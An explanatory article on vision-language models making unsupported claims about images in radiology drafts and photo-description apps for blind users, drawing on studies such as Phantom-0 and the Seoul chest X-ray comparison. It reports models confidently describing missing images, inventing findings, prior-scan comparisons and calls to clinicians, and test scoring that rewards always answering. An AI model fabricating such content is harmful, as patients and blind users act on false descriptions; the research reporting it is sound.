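# Ungrounded visual claims by AI assistants in radiology and in tools for blind people

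## What is an ungrounded visual claim, and which assistants make them?

An ungrounded visual claim is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Most researchers call this error a hallucination. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, make such claims in many of their uses. These errors can directly affect people's safety when models draft reports on X-rays and scans for radiologists, and when they describe photographs that blind and low-vision people take with a phone or camera glasses.

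*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients, and three chest radiologists graded the reports. One case, from Seoul National University Hospital, was a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort. His X-ray showed an enlarged heart and fluid around the left lung, and MedVersa, a model from Harvard University, described both correctly. But it also reported a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse), which he did not have. The study was retrospective, so the error did not affect his treatment.

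The other case comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety document for the company's first widely available image-reading model. The system card quotes a beta tester of Be My AI, a phone app that describes photographs for blind people, who said the app had "very confidently" reported "an item on a menu that was in fact not there".

Such errors are hard to spot from a report's style. The Seoul graders rated MedVersa's language as clear in 88.4% of their assessments, compared with 78.1% for radiologists' reports.

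### How a model turns an image into text

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafts reports at an American academic health system. The software crops the new X-ray and places it on the right half of a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with an earlier one on the left. A neural network called an image encoder divides the square into about 4,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes image features, which are long lists of numbers that capture what the patches look like and how they relate to one another.

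The features then go to a text decoder, a language model that also receives a short prompt with the type of examination, the reason for it, the radiologist's name, and the type and timing of the earlier study. The decoder estimates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the features, the prompt and the text already written. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the report is complete.

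Larger models have much the same design. MAIRA-2 from Microsoft and MedGemma from Google DeepMind, both in the Seoul comparison, use an adapter between the encoder and the language model to convert image features into a form the language model can use. AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, differs more. Its encoder first locates suspicious regions and sorts them into 61 categories of finding, and the language model writes from that output.

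Each word therefore depends on the prompt and the sentence so far as well as the image, and nothing in the basic design checks the finished sentence against the image. A false finding can also occur without random choice. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint of the same title that they had every model take the most probable fragment at each step, which removes chance from the writing. The pneumothorax that MedVersa reported on that film, with those settings, was therefore not due to chance.

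### Fabrication, misreading, omission and mirage

A fabrication is a claim that an image shows an object, finding or piece of text that is absent from it. In one case from the preprint by Lim and colleagues, a 66-year-old woman came in with fever. Every reader judged her chest X-ray normal, but Lingshu, a medical model from Alibaba, reported a breathing tube in her windpipe.

A misreading is a wrong description of something in the image. The clearest cases involve print and numbers. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks and found wrong medicine doses among the errors, such as 100 mg confused with 200 mg. In radiology, a misreading can put a finding on the wrong side of the body. *A SAM2 and VLM-Based Automatic Radiological Reporting System for Pneumothorax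 Detection* (2026) reproduces a report in which a rule-based component located the escaped air on the left while the model's free text put it on the right.

An omission is a failure to mention something important in the image. Lingshu's report on a 26-year-old man with chest pain left out a large pneumothorax on the right, which the other four models in the Seoul study described. A denial goes further, because the assistant states that the thing is absent. One participant in the diary study asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it. The assistant answered that no mould was visible, but a friend nearby then confirmed that there was some. If the photograph showed the mould, the assistant misread it and gave the participant a reason to stop looking, which an omission would not have done.

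A mirage is a confident description of an image that the model never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term and gives the example of a skin photograph that fails to upload, after which the model suggests a diagnosis of melanoma anyway. The paper distinguishes mirages from hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to an input it did receive. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) extends the term to plausible answers about a blank image or an unrelated scan. A confident answer about the wrong scan is no better for the reader, but it is not a mirage under the narrower definition.

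These terms are harder to apply to X-rays than to objects and print. A chest X-ray shows everything in the chest as overlapping shades of grey, and a radiologist infers disease from the pattern. In the 26-year-old man, the air had compressed the lung, and the airless tissue was obvious on the film. MedGemma's report described it as a mass or tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation (lung tissue in which something other than air fills the air spaces). One grader could call this a misreading because the report described something visible on the film, while another could call it a fabrication because there was no tumour. Any count of fabrications in radiology therefore depends on which rule the graders followed.

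Whether a claim counts as ungrounded also depends on what the report is compared with. The feverish woman's film looked normal to every reader, yet a CT scan showed faint abnormal patches in both lungs. If a model had mentioned them, its claim would have been true of the patient even though no reader could find the patches on the film. *ReXTrust* (2024), which presents a detector for such errors, uses the radiologist's written report as its standard. It counted MedVersa's "small right apical pneumothorax" as unsupported because the written report did not confirm it. This method is practical for large collections, but when a model reports something the radiologist overlooked, the model appears to have invented it.

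The word "hallucination" covers different parts of this territory in different papers:

- Lim and colleagues reserve it for information that a single frontal film cannot supply, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, the patient's history or a measurement. They scored the invented pneumothorax as a false positive.
- Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues apply it to any information without matching visual evidence, which would include the pneumothorax.
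- Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, include missed findings as well, as does the review *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (2025).

Lingshu's omission of the large pneumothorax would raise its hallucination rate under the last definition but not under the other two. Rates from different studies can be compared only if the studies define hallucination the same way.

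### What a radiology report is

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of an imaging study, and other clinicians use it to decide on treatment. It usually names the examination and the reason for it, lists any earlier study used for comparison, describes the findings, and ends with an overall interpretation, called the impression or conclusion. Huang and colleagues print a sample report on a knee X-ray taken for pain. The findings describe an artificial joint with its parts in the expected position, no fracture, some gas left from surgery, and a large piece of bone-like material at the back of the joint. The conclusion mentions only a knee replacement with no sign of a hardware problem.

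The sample describes that piece of material as "redemonstrated", meaning that it was visible on an earlier image. This wording is legitimate when the model has received the earlier image, as this one had. In the Seoul study the models received a single film each, so Lingshu had no earlier film to support the comparison statements it wrote about the 35-year-old man.

Radiologists normally dictate a report and then sign it. In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes a first version, which a senior radiologist, the attending, verifies and corrects. With draft reports, a model writes the first version instead of a trainee, and a radiologist checks, edits and signs it. Huang and colleagues studied a health system with 12 hospitals, where a server received each image along with basic clinical data and produced a draft in a median of three seconds. The draft appeared in the radiologist's usual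 reporting software. Radiologists there used drafts for 11,980 X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024.

Hospitals still mostly use this technology to draft reports. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026), most reported applications use AI for assistive tasks such as templated drafting and don't let it write the impression on its own. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a plan to deploy a drafting model called MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic. The plan calls for radiologists to check every statement about the position of a tube or line against the image, because the model was weak at recognising misplaced ones.

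### What the description apps do

Be My Eyes began as a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by live video. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe photographs. Microsoft's Seeing AI is older than Be My AI and started with simpler software for recognising objects and reading text. In early 2026, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues listed Seeing AI, Be My AI and a third app, Envision, as mainstream products that use vision-language models.

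In each of these apps, the user takes a photograph, hears a description and can then ask questions about it. For their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built such an app, modelled on Seeing AI and running OpenAI's GPT-4o, to record exchanges between user and model. They instructed the model to limit its first description to one sentence. Participants asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 recorded uses, often to have a label read out or to learn a detail missing from the description. With each question, the app sent the photograph again together with the whole conversation so far, so an error in the first description became part of the input for every later answer.

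Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 users of Be My AI and found similar habits. People used the assistant's "ask more" function to match clothes, check make-up, examine text and find out what a dog was doing.

Much of the new development in 2025 and 2026 went into smart glasses. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in March that wearers of Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses could reach friends, relatives and company service centres by voice. Wearers can also call a volunteer, who sees through the frame's camera, according to the Be My Eyes page on the glasses. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) list a newer model, Muse Spark, for the glasses from the end of June. Double Tap's *PiccyBot Expands to Smart Glasses as Meta Opens Platform to Third-Party Apps* reports a beta test of another developer's description app on the glasses. Double Tap's *ScribeMe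 Expands AI Accessibility Tools with Continuous “Live Assist”* covers an app that keeps describing the surroundings after a single request.

### Who can look again

Radiologists who doubt a sentence in a draft can check it against the image, which is open in front of them and stays in the hospital's archive afterwards. They have the training to judge it, but checking takes time, and hospitals adopt drafts partly to save time. Huang and colleagues found that documenting a study took a mean of 160 seconds with a draft and 189 seconds without. Long drafts take longer to check. In the Seoul study, the median length of the radiologists' reports was 5 words, in keeping with the terse Korean style, while that of MedGemma's was 275.

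A blind user who doubts a description usually can't check it against the image. Some people with low vision can make out part of the scene. Others rely on touch, memory of a familiar room, another photograph or a sighted person. One person interviewed by Xie and colleagues said that Be My AI had described an object behind her. She searched, found nothing, and then asked someone, who confirmed that nothing was there. The false description led her to seek another person's help, which people use the app largely to avoid.

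Help is easier to find than it once was. In its April 2026 newsletter, Be My Eyes counted 10 million volunteers for 1 million users. But a volunteer sees whatever the user shows, and about one in six uses in the diary study involved sensitive material, including medical and financial papers and people's faces. Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Winter Update Brings New Features* describes a new option to keep a photograph from Be My AI along with its description. The user can show the photograph to someone later, but with a continuous spoken description, the scene may have changed before anyone can compare it with the description.

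If nobody checks a radiology draft, a false sentence in it enters the patient's record under a radiologist's signature. Other doctors then act on it as a colleague's finding, and the patient can seldom judge the image. Blind users act directly on descriptions that nobody has checked. A participant in the diary study received the wrong seat number on an aeroplane and discovered the mistake in the confusion of boarding. A wrong dose read from a medicine label may never be discovered that way, which is one reason Be My Eyes warns users not to rely on Be My AI for prescriptions.

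## Why do models describe things that are not in the image?

A vision-language model is usually built from a language model trained only on text, so the prompt and the words already written strongly influence its prediction of the next word. A clear image normally outweighs this influence. When the image adds little information, the model produces the word that the text makes most likely, and readers cannot tell from the finished sentence whether the wording came from the image or the text.

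An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an app is describing a packet of painkillers and has written "ibuprofen tablets", so that the strength comes next. P(word | text) is the probability of each strength given the words alone: 70% for 200 mg, 25% for 400 mg and 5% for 600 mg. The packet actually says 400 mg. P(word | image, text) is the probability once the photograph counts as well, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, connects the two:

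P(word | image, text) ∝ P(word | text) × P(image | word, text)

In words, multiply each starting probability by how well the photograph fits that strength, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Photograph (invented numbers) | Fit with 400 mg compared with the other strengths | 200 mg | 400 mg | 600 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 50 times better | 5% | 94% | under 1% |
| Blurred | 2 times better | 56% | 40% | 4% |
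| Missing | No difference | 70% | 25% | 5% |

The blurred photograph is still stronger evidence for 400 mg than for 200 mg, but the model writes 200 mg. A real network estimates P(word | image, text) directly instead of doing this multiplication, and training determines how much weight the image gets.

A model can misread a detail, or fabricate one, by relying on what is common in similar material. For instance, it may list a dish that is not on the menu in the photo because most menus of that kind offer it. Radiology reports often mention earlier scans, so a model trained on them may write a comparison when it has only one film.

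### What models describe when there is no image

Removing the image shows what a model will describe from expectation alone. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University tested this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, handwriting, licence plates and crowds. Each question refers to an image, but the researchers sent only the text. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

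The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate of over 60%. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a complete report of a normal film, with findings and an impression. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. For the same non-existent microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

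Most models described a missing image 90 to 100% of the time when the researchers added an instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The instruction should encourage care, but it also implies that there is an image. The companies' own chat products noticed the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interfaces that other developers use. But when a line gave the number of attachments as one, the chat products described missing images at similar rates. Software can add such a line automatically, so a failed upload might produce the same conditions in an app or a hospital system.

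The judging method probably inflates these rates somewhat, because it counted any answer without a hedge as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested a version of this judge that ran on a smaller model, comparing it with human labels for 420 responses. People agreed with only 48% of the mirages it reported. The sample included responses to wrong images, which the two studies treat differently, so this figure cannot be used to correct the Phantom-0 rates.

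Asadi and colleagues also examined which diseases a model invents. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a skin mole, 200 times each, changing only the random seed. They told the model there was one attachment, but attached nothing. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were more common, and they included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

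This bias towards disease plausibly comes from the training data, since people tend to publish and ask about images that show something noteworthy. The request for a diagnosis may also have contributed. A mirage does not have to contain disease, since GPT-5 reported a normal chest when asked a more neutral question.

### How models pass image tests without the images

Without images, models also answer many questions correctly. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score:

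mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 43.8% of the questions in a microscopy test correctly without images and 61.5% with them, which gives it a mirage score of about 71%. Across four models and six tests, the average score was 70 to 80%. Scores on individual tests ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical tests towards the top.

These scores include lucky guesses. If a model gets 75% on a yes/no test with images and about 50% without them by guessing at random, its mirage score is about 67%. One of the six tests, on radiology images, used yes/no questions, and most of the others were multiple-choice.

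How much the image helps also depends heavily on the task. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports the average accuracy of five models on ten sets of questions, with and without images. On scanned documents, accuracy rose from 12% without the image to 89% with it. It rose from 31% to 67% on a set of chest X-ray questions, but only from 41% to 43% on expert medical questions. Models clearly use the image when a blind person asks them to read a letter aloud. On medical questions, a high score is weaker evidence that the model used the scan.

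Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

The text-only model could do this because the wording of the questions and options gives away information. For example, a question about which side the fluid is on reveals that there is fluid. The model had 100,000 examples to learn these patterns from, an advantage a radiologist reading films does not have. Its result discredits the test as a measure of reading X-rays and makes other models' high scores on it hard to interpret.

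GPT-5.1 scored lower on three tests when the researchers added a sentence to the questions saying that the image was gone and asking for its best guess. In a test of 30 academic subjects, the added sentence lowered its score in 23 subjects, raised it in five and made no difference in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, but otherwise continues as if it had the image, drawing on patterns it has absorbed from similar questions. The painkiller example suggests a simpler version, in which the added sentence changes the text and therefore P(word | text), because exam questions in the training data seldom come with such a warning. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the test, which is consistent with this. But the guessing experiment covered one model, and the researchers did not examine its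 internal workings.

### Models released since the study

None of the later tests described here repeats Phantom-0, so they give no direct comparison with its 60%. The broadest evidence comes from Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, who gave 28 models 1,116 laboratory science questions with and without the images. Only 9.2% of the answers without images stated that the image was missing and declined to answer. The rate varied widely among models released in 2026:

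| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

The mirage score is 57% for Gemini 4 Argon and 37% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is artificially low because it refused 500 questions when it had the images, and refusals counted as wrong. The last column cannot be turned into a mirage rate by subtraction, because the prompt asked for an answer and a guess with a warning about the missing image counted as one.

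Some models do much better when a test lets them answer that the image or evidence is missing. In *SalArt-VQA* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the option "no image was provided" every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 32.1% of cases. *EarthRecord* (2026) let models answer "insufficient evidence" to questions about satellite images. When that was correct, ten models each chose it in at least 30 of 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash chose it in only five. GPT-6 Astra also gave that answer in 38.8% of runs on recognition questions that could be answered from the images, usually without opening an image.

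Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), when images were withheld, Google's Gemma 4 declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 never declined. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Miah, Haque and colleagues found mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0% for 14 models, using the wider definition of mirage, which covers unrelated images. So the problem persists in newer models, but a model's release date is a poor guide to how often it occurs.

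### From missing images to real ones

A model that describes an image when none was provided can still use the images it does receive. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. To find out whether expectations also cause errors on real photographs, researchers need to test models on pictures in which the expected thing is absent.

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released in 2026 on 452 real photographs with one essential part edited out, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. The models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They correctly answered "not visible" for 40 to 70% of the pictures. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 46.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 54.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best, for 70.1%. Three people who did not know which pictures were edited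 scored 98%. All nine models failed on 73 of the pictures.

The models were right 94 to 100% of the time on the original photographs. This alone doesn't show that they used the image, because a model that ignored it could also answer that a bicycle has a handlebar. But such a model would fail on every edited picture, and these models got some of them right. So they did use the image, but they still often answered according to what they expected rather than what it showed.

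Luo and colleagues also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming any parts in the question. Depending on the model, the lists included the missing part for 20 to 49% of the edited pictures, which is fabrication. The task is close to what a description app does, but these errors should be rarer in everyday use because most bicycles, for example, have handlebars. The study included no X-rays, so it doesn't give an error rate for radiology.

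Expectation is only one source of error on real images. Han and colleagues sorted their models' wrong answers by main cause. In the median model, 33.4% of errors came from reading the image imprecisely, such as taking a wrong value from a graph, and 21.5% came from prior knowledge that overrode the image.

### Looking inside the model

A correct answer does not show whether the model used the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) therefore trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise mirage-like answers from a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes an input. They used activations from two open models that had been given the image.

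The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as normal if the model declined to answer without it. They then paired paraphrases of one question about the same image, one with a mirage-like answer and one with a normal answer, so that a probe could not tell the two apart by topic alone.

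On radiology questions, the basic probe labelled 75% of answers correctly for the smaller model, Ovis2.5, and 72% for the larger one, Qwen3-VL. Guessing would give 50%. On two other sets of questions, its accuracy was 57 to 68%. A classifier given only the text of the responses scored about 60% on radiology. The activations therefore contain some information that the wording does not, but not enough to identify individual mirages reliably.

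Another probe reached 96 to 97% on radiology by using the difference between the model's activations with and without the image. This score is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, and an image that hardly changes the answer probably hardly changes the activations either.

The method can also mislabel answers. If a model uses an X-ray to answer "no" correctly but would have guessed "no" without it, the method still labels that answer mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that is not there. If they are right, removing textual clues from training data would help only with the first kind. They have not yet tested this proposal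 by altering the activations.

Luo and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to tell photographs with a part edited out from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.89 to 0.94 in almost every layer, while the model's immediate answers scored 0.82. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it identified only 29% of the missing parts. The model may have detected that a part was missing but failed to use that information in its answer. The probes may instead have detected traces left by the editing, since a related probe did equally well on a patch of the picture far from the missing part.

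### Training that rewards an answer

Training gives a model surprisingly little reason to look at the image when the question already makes the answer likely. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* expresses this in terms of the training loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. Let A be the answer, V the image and Q the question. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best one that uses it, and the gap is

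H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H measures how uncertain the answer is, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is "no" for 95% of the training films. The uncertainty before looking at the film is then 0.29 bits, so looking can reduce the average loss by at most that much, compared with up to a full bit if the answers were evenly split. A model that ignored these films would miss nearly every pneumothorax, so the same weakness can cause omissions as well as fabrications.

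Ordinary training data also contains few or no examples where the model should decline to answer because the image is missing or wrong. The paper tested whether this matters on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, using black images, wrong images of the right kind and unrelated images. In 44.7% of cases, the unmodified model answered as if the image supported the question. The rate rose to 96.4% after further training only on questions with the correct image and answer.

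Adding examples of unanswerable questions about valid images lowered the rate only to 77.3%. Training on black and wrong images, with refusal as the correct response, lowered it to 6.1%, but the model then also declined more questions that it could have answered. This is good evidence that the choice of training examples can cause or prevent the behaviour. However, the experiment used a single small model, and companies train their products in more stages.

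When a test counts refusals as wrong answers, developers who optimise for its scores also have a reason to prefer a model that always answers. Han and colleagues scored refusals this way even when the image was missing. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored almost the same with images, but without them Gemini scored 11.5 points higher, probably in large part because it hardly ever declined to answer.

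### Questions that assume an answer

Users can introduce a false expectation through their questions. Someone who asks "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture. Asadi and colleagues give this question as an example of their wording, so their mirage rates partly reflect how models respond to such assumptions. A radiology system that includes the reason for the examination in its prompt may introduce a suspected disease in the same way. A blind person who asks an app "What flavour is this yoghurt?" has told it that the pot contains yoghurt.

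Asking for a short reply can also increase unsupported answers. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an instruction to answer directly doubled the unmodified model's rate of unsupported answers to black and wrong images, from 44.7% to 89.9%. In a version trained to decline, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. These experiments varied the instructions but not the questions, so they do not isolate the effect of a false assumption in a question.

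On real photographs, mentioning the part made less difference. After Luo and colleagues corrected the listing task results for parts that models also left out when the parts were present, the detection rates were within eight percentage points of those from the direct question. Instructions to act as a careful visual inspector and work step by step helped more, raising the share of missing parts that Qwen3-VL-8B noticed from 29.4% to 45.6%. However, the model also wrongly reported parts as missing in 7.5% of the original photographs, up from about 3%.

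## What have AI-written radiology reports invented?

AI-written radiology reports have described diseases that the patient did not have, comparisons with scans that the model never received, conversations that never took place and medical history that nobody supplied. Models invent diseases much as they list bicycle handlebars in photographs that show none. They invent comparisons, conversations and histories because the radiologists who wrote the training reports knew things that were not in the image, and a model trained on those reports copies the wording without having the knowledge.

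### Findings that were not there

The 35-year-old man in whom MedVersa falsely reported a pneumothorax had a CT scan the same day. Lim and colleagues report that the scan confirmed the fluid around his left lung and showed that the sac around his heart was thickened and also held fluid. Doctors may treat a large pneumothorax by inserting a tube through the chest wall, so a false report of one could lead to a needless procedure, or at least to another scan.

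*HalluCXR* (2026) tested six models on chest X-rays and found that they most often invented common findings: lung opacities (pale patches in the lung), fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. They tended to miss rarer findings, including fractures and pneumothorax. The paper attributes this to the training data, where common findings appear more often.

A report of a rare finding may still deserve more suspicion than a report of a common one. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) introduces RadTex, an early report-writing model that was more often correct when it reported a finding that was common in its training data.

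The two results are compatible. In a hypothetical example, a model reports fluid correctly on 200 films and wrongly on 100, and a fracture correctly on 5 and wrongly on 10. It invents fluid ten times as often as fractures, but two-thirds of its fracture reports are false, compared with one-third of its fluid reports.

Models have invented findings on CT scans too. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) is a Google paper on Med-Gemini, a family of Gemini models further trained on medical data. A radiologist compared the model's reports on 92 head and neck CT studies with the original reports. In the cases where only the original would have led to the right treatment, about half of the model's errors were missed findings and the other half were fabrications, such as cysts or subdural haematomas (blood collected between the brain and its outer covering).

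A small change in the wording of a question can lead a model to invent diagnoses. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), an article mostly about a different error, describes tests by Judy Gichoya, a radiology professor at Emory University. MedGemma answered correctly when she asked about an X-ray that showed free gas under the diaphragm, but it invented several diagnoses when she reworded the question slightly.

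### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiologists compare a new scan with earlier ones whenever they can, because a shadow that has been there for five years means something different from one that appeared this week. Their reports therefore often use words such as "unchanged", "stable" and "new". Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, counted such words in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports that developers often use for training. At least one of 18 keywords linked to earlier examinations appeared in 76.3% of the reports, and "unchanged" appeared in 28.5%. The first figure somewhat overcounts references to earlier examinations, because it includes phrases such as "emphysematous change", which describes the lungs as they are now.

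In the simplest form of training, developers give the model one film and the radiologist's report on it, but not the earlier film that the radiologist also looked at. If the radiologist wrote "small pleural effusion, unchanged", training rewards the model for predicting "unchanged". A single film cannot show whether the fluid has changed, so the model can at best learn how often radiologists add the word in similar reports.

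Suppose they add "unchanged" for 60% of films with a little fluid (another invented number). A model that has learned the training reports accurately then gives "unchanged" a probability of about 60%. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, as in the Seoul study, it will therefore write "unchanged" in the report for every such film, including those of patients who have never had a scan before.

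Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained MedGemma-4B, a small version of MedGemma, on single chest X-rays without any history. Yet the reports printed in their paper, *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, describe changes since an earlier scan. One listed an enlarged heart, a small amount of fluid on the left and an opacity behind the heart, and called all three "unchanged". Another reported "interval placement of a right-sided pigtail catheter", meaning that someone had inserted a thin drain since the last scan, and added that the fluid on that side had decreased. A third reported that fluid on both sides had increased.

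Some patients in the collection did have earlier scans, so some of these statements may have been true by luck, but the model had no basis for any of the statements. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that falsely reporting a finding as "stable" can delay treatment, and falsely reporting it as "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures.

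Invented comparisons can also replace useful information. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "cardiac size is unchanged", which leaves open whether the heart is a normal size. Several of the MedGemma-4B reports likewise call the outline of the heart and the centre of the chest "stable" without describing it.

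### What earlier scans and cleaner training text change

If the missing scan causes the problem, developers can supply it. Kang and colleagues trained a second version of MedGemma-4B with the material a radiologist would have had: other views, the reason for the examination, the technique and up to two earlier studies with their reports. They then gave both versions new films without any of this material and searched the output for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison.

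| Part of the report | Trained on single films | Trained with context and earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% contained a comparison word | 10.7% |
| Impression | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The second version had learned that comparisons go with earlier scans, so it wrote fewer comparisons when there was no earlier scan. The word search is crude, because "new" and "increased" can appear without any comparison, but the same search was used for both versions. A quarter of the impressions still contained such words, which is a lot for a model that had nothing to compare.

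Kang and colleagues also scored how well the findings agreed with those of radiologists. When writing without context, the two versions scored about the same on the main test set (40.2 and 40.6 out of 100). With the full context, the second version reached 43.4. Most of this gain came from the other views and the description of the technique. The earlier studies, added last, raised the score by only 0.3 points for findings and 1.2 points for impressions. On this evidence, training with earlier scans helps mainly by making the model invent fewer comparisons.

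This remedy may not be enough on its own. Microsoft designed MAIRA-2 to take an earlier study as input, but when Lim and colleagues left that input blank, the model still wrote comparison statements, for example about a 29-year-old man with chest discomfort.

The other remedy is to remove the comparisons from the training text. 43.0% of RadTex's reports referred to earlier examinations. Its developers used a word search to find and delete training sentences with such references, then trained the model again, which cut the references by 99.8%. They counted the remaining references with the same search, so both steps would have missed comparisons that were worded differently.

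Deletion also lowered RadTex's clinical accuracy score by 4.0%, probably because the deleted sentences contained findings as well as comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues give the example "heart size is stable". An editor has to replace this sentence with a description of the heart's current size, which may require looking at the film.

Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite report sentences that referred to earlier exams, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". They then trained a model on about 20,000 pairs of original and edited reports to prefer the edited version. The number of lines with invented comparisons fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level, even though GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier exams from the training reports. The training had little effect on clinical accuracy.

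Li and colleagues object that a model trained only on cleaned text can no longer write a true comparison when it does receive an earlier scan. This matters for hospitals, because a drafting system like the one Huang and colleagues studied receives the earlier image and should report what has changed. It matters less for a clinic with no earlier scans to give the model. Li and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal activations while it writes, and software can switch off this adjustment when an earlier scan is available. On MIMIC-CXR, the adjustment lowered a score for comparison language by about a fifth, so much of the problem remained.

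### Conversations, history and views that the model did not have

Radiologists also record what they did, such as phoning the doctor in charge about an urgent finding. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* reproduces a radiologist's report on a case of pneumonia that ends "Discussed with Dr", followed by a blank where the name had been. A model trained on reports like this can learn to write the same kind of ending.

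Lim and colleagues report that MedVersa correctly described a large pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man, but also wrote that someone had been told about it. MedVersa had no means of contacting anyone. The study does not trace the sentence to particular training reports, but radiologists would normally phone through a large pneumothorax, so the sentence probably followed a pattern in those reports.

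This invention is dangerous because a doctor who reads that a colleague already knows about a collapsed lung may not make the call meant to protect the patient. The radiologist can't tell from the film whether the conversation took place, and has to rely on memory or ask someone, as blind users of description apps often do.

Medical history is harder to judge, because an image can show some of it. One RadTex report mentioned an earlier operation through the breastbone, and the film supported this by showing the wires that surgeons use to close the bone. In the Seoul study, the film and CT scan of the 29-year-old man showed air in the centre of his chest and under the skin. MedGemma received only the film, with no age, symptoms or history. Its report contained medical information that it had inferred, and the researchers marked this as a hallucination.

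Med-Gemini received one frontal film of a patient with overinflated lungs and reported, among other things, that the chest was deeper than normal from front to back. A radiologist who reviewed the example called this a hallucination, because doctors usually see increased depth on a side view. The patient's own radiologist had a side view from the same examination and also found overinflated lungs. The statement may well have been true, but the model could not have measured depth on the frontal film.

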